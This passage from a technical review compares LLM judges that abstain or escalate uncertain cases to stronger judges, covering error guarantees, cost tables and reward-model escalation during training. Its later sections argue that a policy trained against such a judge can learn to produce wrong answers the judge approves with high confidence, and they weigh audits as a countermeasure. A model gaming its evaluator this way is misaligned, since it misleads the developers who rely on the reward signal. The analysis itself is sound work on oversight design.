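Much of the gain comes from better accuracy. On PopQA, a judge that always searches is right 88% of the time, so a user who tolerates a 20% error rate can accept every verdict and ignore the judge's confidence. With a 5% error limit, coverage was 12% on TriviaQA and zero on the other three datasets.

The last column matters for the guarantee because the researchers searched every pair of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage. Their bound has a 5% chance of failure for a single pair chosen in advance, but the chance can be much higher for the best-looking pair out of thousands. The corrected version divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which lowers coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. This correction is too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases, and average error stayed within the limit in tests without it. But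 only those tests support the 82% figure, which has no formal guarantee.

In a control experiment, the judge received the search prompt without any search results, and coverage on HotpotQA was already 57%. Changing the prompt therefore accounts for 52 of the 69 points gained with search on that dataset. The paper's stated figure of 7% or less for coverage without search leaves out this control.

Three months later, the same searches returned substantially different pages, but the old thresholds still kept average error within every limit tested. Badshah and colleagues say that a new task, a new judge or a new model writing the answers would require refitting the thresholds.

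### Escalating to a stronger judge

Li and colleagues tested escalation from JEV to much more expensive judges. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and only the pairs on which its averaged confidence was below a threshold went to the stronger judge. They set each threshold using 96 labelled pairs, choosing the lowest value at which the two-judge scheme was no more than two points less accurate than the stronger judge alone. They then applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs.

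With GPT-6 as the stronger judge, the threshold was 0.9. The scheme escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which included 85% of JEV's errors. It judged 93.4% of all pairs correctly, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The table breaks this result down by benchmark and adds two other tests.

| Stronger judge and test | Threshold | Escalated | Change in accuracy (points) | Share of stronger judge's fee |
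|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, RewardBench | 0.9 | 25% | +1.27 | 27% |
| GPT-6, JudgeBench | 0.9 | 65% | −0.74 | 67% |
| GPT-5.6, RewardBench | 0.7 | 9% | +0.82 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6, JudgeBench | 0.7 | 28.5% | −4.81 | 34% |
| GPT-6, live test on PPE | 0.95 | 68% | 0.00 | 69% |
| GPT-6, live test on new JudgeBench pairs | 0.99 | 89% | 0.00 | 91% |

A scheme that combines two judges can beat the stronger one if the cheaper one is right on some cases that the stronger one gets wrong. But some of the gain here may come from wrong labels. When reviewers re-examined 29 RewardBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed, they sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5. The two judges are level on that benchmark under the original labels, but GPT-6 is three points ahead under the reviewed ones.

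The 4.81-point loss shows that a threshold can work well overall but fail on one kind of case. Over all 1,610 pairs, the scheme with GPT-5.6 lost only 0.12 points. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier RewardBench pairs mostly determined the choice of 0.7 as the threshold.

#### A margin for small samples

For later tests, Li and colleagues used a more cautious rule. Each labelled case gets a value d, which is −1 if the scheme is wrong and the stronger judge is right, +1 if it's the other way round, and 0 otherwise. With n cases, a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, a threshold passes only if

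m − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

Suppose that a threshold loses two cases out of 100 and gains none. The mean is −0.02, exactly at the limit, and the standard deviation s is about 0.141. The bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.0141, or about −0.043. The true loss could plausibly be as large as 4.3 points, so the threshold fails. Three losses and one gain give the same mean but a bound of −5.3 points. Even one loss and one gain, with a mean of zero, give a bound of −2.3 points, which also fails.

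The rule is too lenient when there are no losses and no gains, because s and the bound are then both zero. A scheme that loses 3% of cases would still have no losses in 100 cases about 5% of the time. An exact binomial bound would require 149 cases without a loss to rule out a loss of two points.

The cautious rule still worked much better than the original rule. A simulation repeatedly drew new labelled samples from the 1,850 preference pairs. In 40% to 50% of draws, the original rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points, however many labels it had. The cautious rule did so in about 5% of draws with 96 labels, and in 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

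#### The live test

Li and colleagues then fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it on 570 pairs from two sets they hadn't used before. JEV was weak on both sets, with 76.1% accuracy against GPT-6's 90.2%. They labelled 100 other pairs from each set to choose the thresholds. On PPE, a threshold of 0.9 failed because of the two-case loss worked out above, and 0.95 passed.

The scheme matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly by escalating 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the fee and almost no time. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 would have cut the fee to 62% of GPT-6's but lowered accuracy by half a point.

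Escalation can't correct an error that both judges make. JEV made 75 errors on JudgeBench, and GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of them, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two judges would leave those 15 uncorrected.

### Escalation during training

A developer can also use escalation to supply rewards. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model to compare two responses and passed its uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

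One way to choose which comparisons to escalate to a stronger judge is to measure the reward model's uncertainty by how far each pair of responses lies from its training data, using its internal activations. This method doesn't use how close the probability is to 0.5. A comparison can be close because people disagree about it, and a stronger judge may not help with that.

On RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44% to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for sending the same number at random. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.1%.

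The researchers then trained a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters on about 20,000 prompts. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 24.5% before training. It rose to 28.1% after training with the reward model alone, 28.5% with 17.5% of comparisons escalated at random, and 29.8% with 18.3% escalated by uncertainty. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted scores for these three methods were 25.4%, 26.0% and 26.5%, in the same order. Escalation by uncertainty scored highest on both benchmarks, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't report whether the reward model became less reliable on unescalated comparisons during training.

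### Can abstention replace robustness?

Abstention can replace robustness only if the judge's confidence falls even on errors that nobody has foreseen, and the evidence that it does is mixed. JEV's confidence fell on many, but not all, of the RM-Bench pairs that misled it. The measure that Xu and colleagues use is a better candidate because it is meant to flag unfamiliar responses of any kind. Yet on RM-Bench's hard pairs, escalating 44% of all comparisons raised accuracy only from 44.9% to 65.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 78.9%, so the measure must have failed to flag many misleading answers as unfamiliar.

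A guarantee limits only the average error on cases like the labelled ones, so it may not hold if the cases change. Suppose a trick that always fools the judge affects 1% of accepted verdicts, and 5% of the others are wrong. A test with 500 accepted verdicts would find about 30 errors and could properly certify an error limit of 10%. If the trick later spreads to 30% of accepted verdicts, the error rate rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%.

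Training can produce that change. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the judge approves two wrong answers, the first with a confidence of 0.6 and the second with 0.95. If undecided answers get no reward, only the second is rewarded. If the developer drops undecided answers from training, the first has no effect and the second is still reinforced. If the developer escalates them, the stronger judge will probably reject the first, but the second is never sent to it. In each case, the second answer is still rewarded, so the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge approves with high confidence.

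This argument rests on how the rules work. None of the studies above measured how errors among accepted verdicts change when a policy trains against a judge that abstains. But the argument fits the rising false-positive rates that researchers have seen when policies train against judges that always answer.

The problem is much smaller when the outputs being judged have not been selected for the judge's approval. For example, a company that grades a fixed archive of customer-service replies can label a random sample of them, apply Jung and colleagues' method and rely on the result. In such cases, having the judge abstain when its confidence is low can largely replace making it more robust.

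### What it costs to keep the threshold valid

A developer who lets the judge abstain doesn't have to keep one threshold throughout training. The developer can label the policy's latest answers, refit the threshold, audit accepted verdicts at random and require higher confidence before accepting a verdict. These options are a good defense of abstention, but each has drawbacks.

To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a developer needs to check 59 of them against fresh labels and find no errors, or check roughly 200 if 2% are wrong. Repeating the 200-label check twenty times during a training run takes about 4,000 labels. At five minutes per label and the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid their annotators, that comes to about 333 hours and $5,000. Labels from mathematicians or doctors would cost far more.

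Refitting the threshold repeatedly makes a bad threshold more likely. If each refit has a 5% chance of failure, 20 independent refits have a 64% chance of producing at least one bad threshold. Keeping the total chance at 5% means allowing 0.25% per refit, which raises the minimum number of error-free verdicts from 59 to 117. The policy also changes between refits, so each threshold is fitted to answers that are already slightly out of date.

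Reviewing only low-confidence verdicts will never reveal a confident error, so reviewers also have to audit a random sample of accepted verdicts. If a new trick for fooling the judge affects 1% of accepted verdicts, 300 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 audits. The reviewer also has to notice the error, which may be hard when the answer is convincing.

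Audits can discourage a trick as well as reveal it, but only with a large penalty. Suppose a wrong answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and −K if an audit catches it, and that the developer audits a share q of accepted answers. The trick stops paying on average when

K > (1 − q)/q

With 1% of answers audited, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the reward. Penalties that rare and that large would make training erratic.

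**Stricter thresholds** reduce coverage or increase escalation. In the live test by Li and colleagues, a threshold of 0.99 on JudgeBench saved only 9% of GPT-6's fee. Stricter thresholds also don't protect against an answer that the judge approves with a confidence of 0.999. As the threshold approaches 1, nearly every case goes to the stronger judge, which then has to be robust itself.

All of these drawbacks are smaller for a judge that is harder to mislead. It makes fewer confident errors for audits to find, and a user can accept more of its verdicts at the same error rate. Abstention is therefore a useful addition to robustness, but a poor replacement for it in training.
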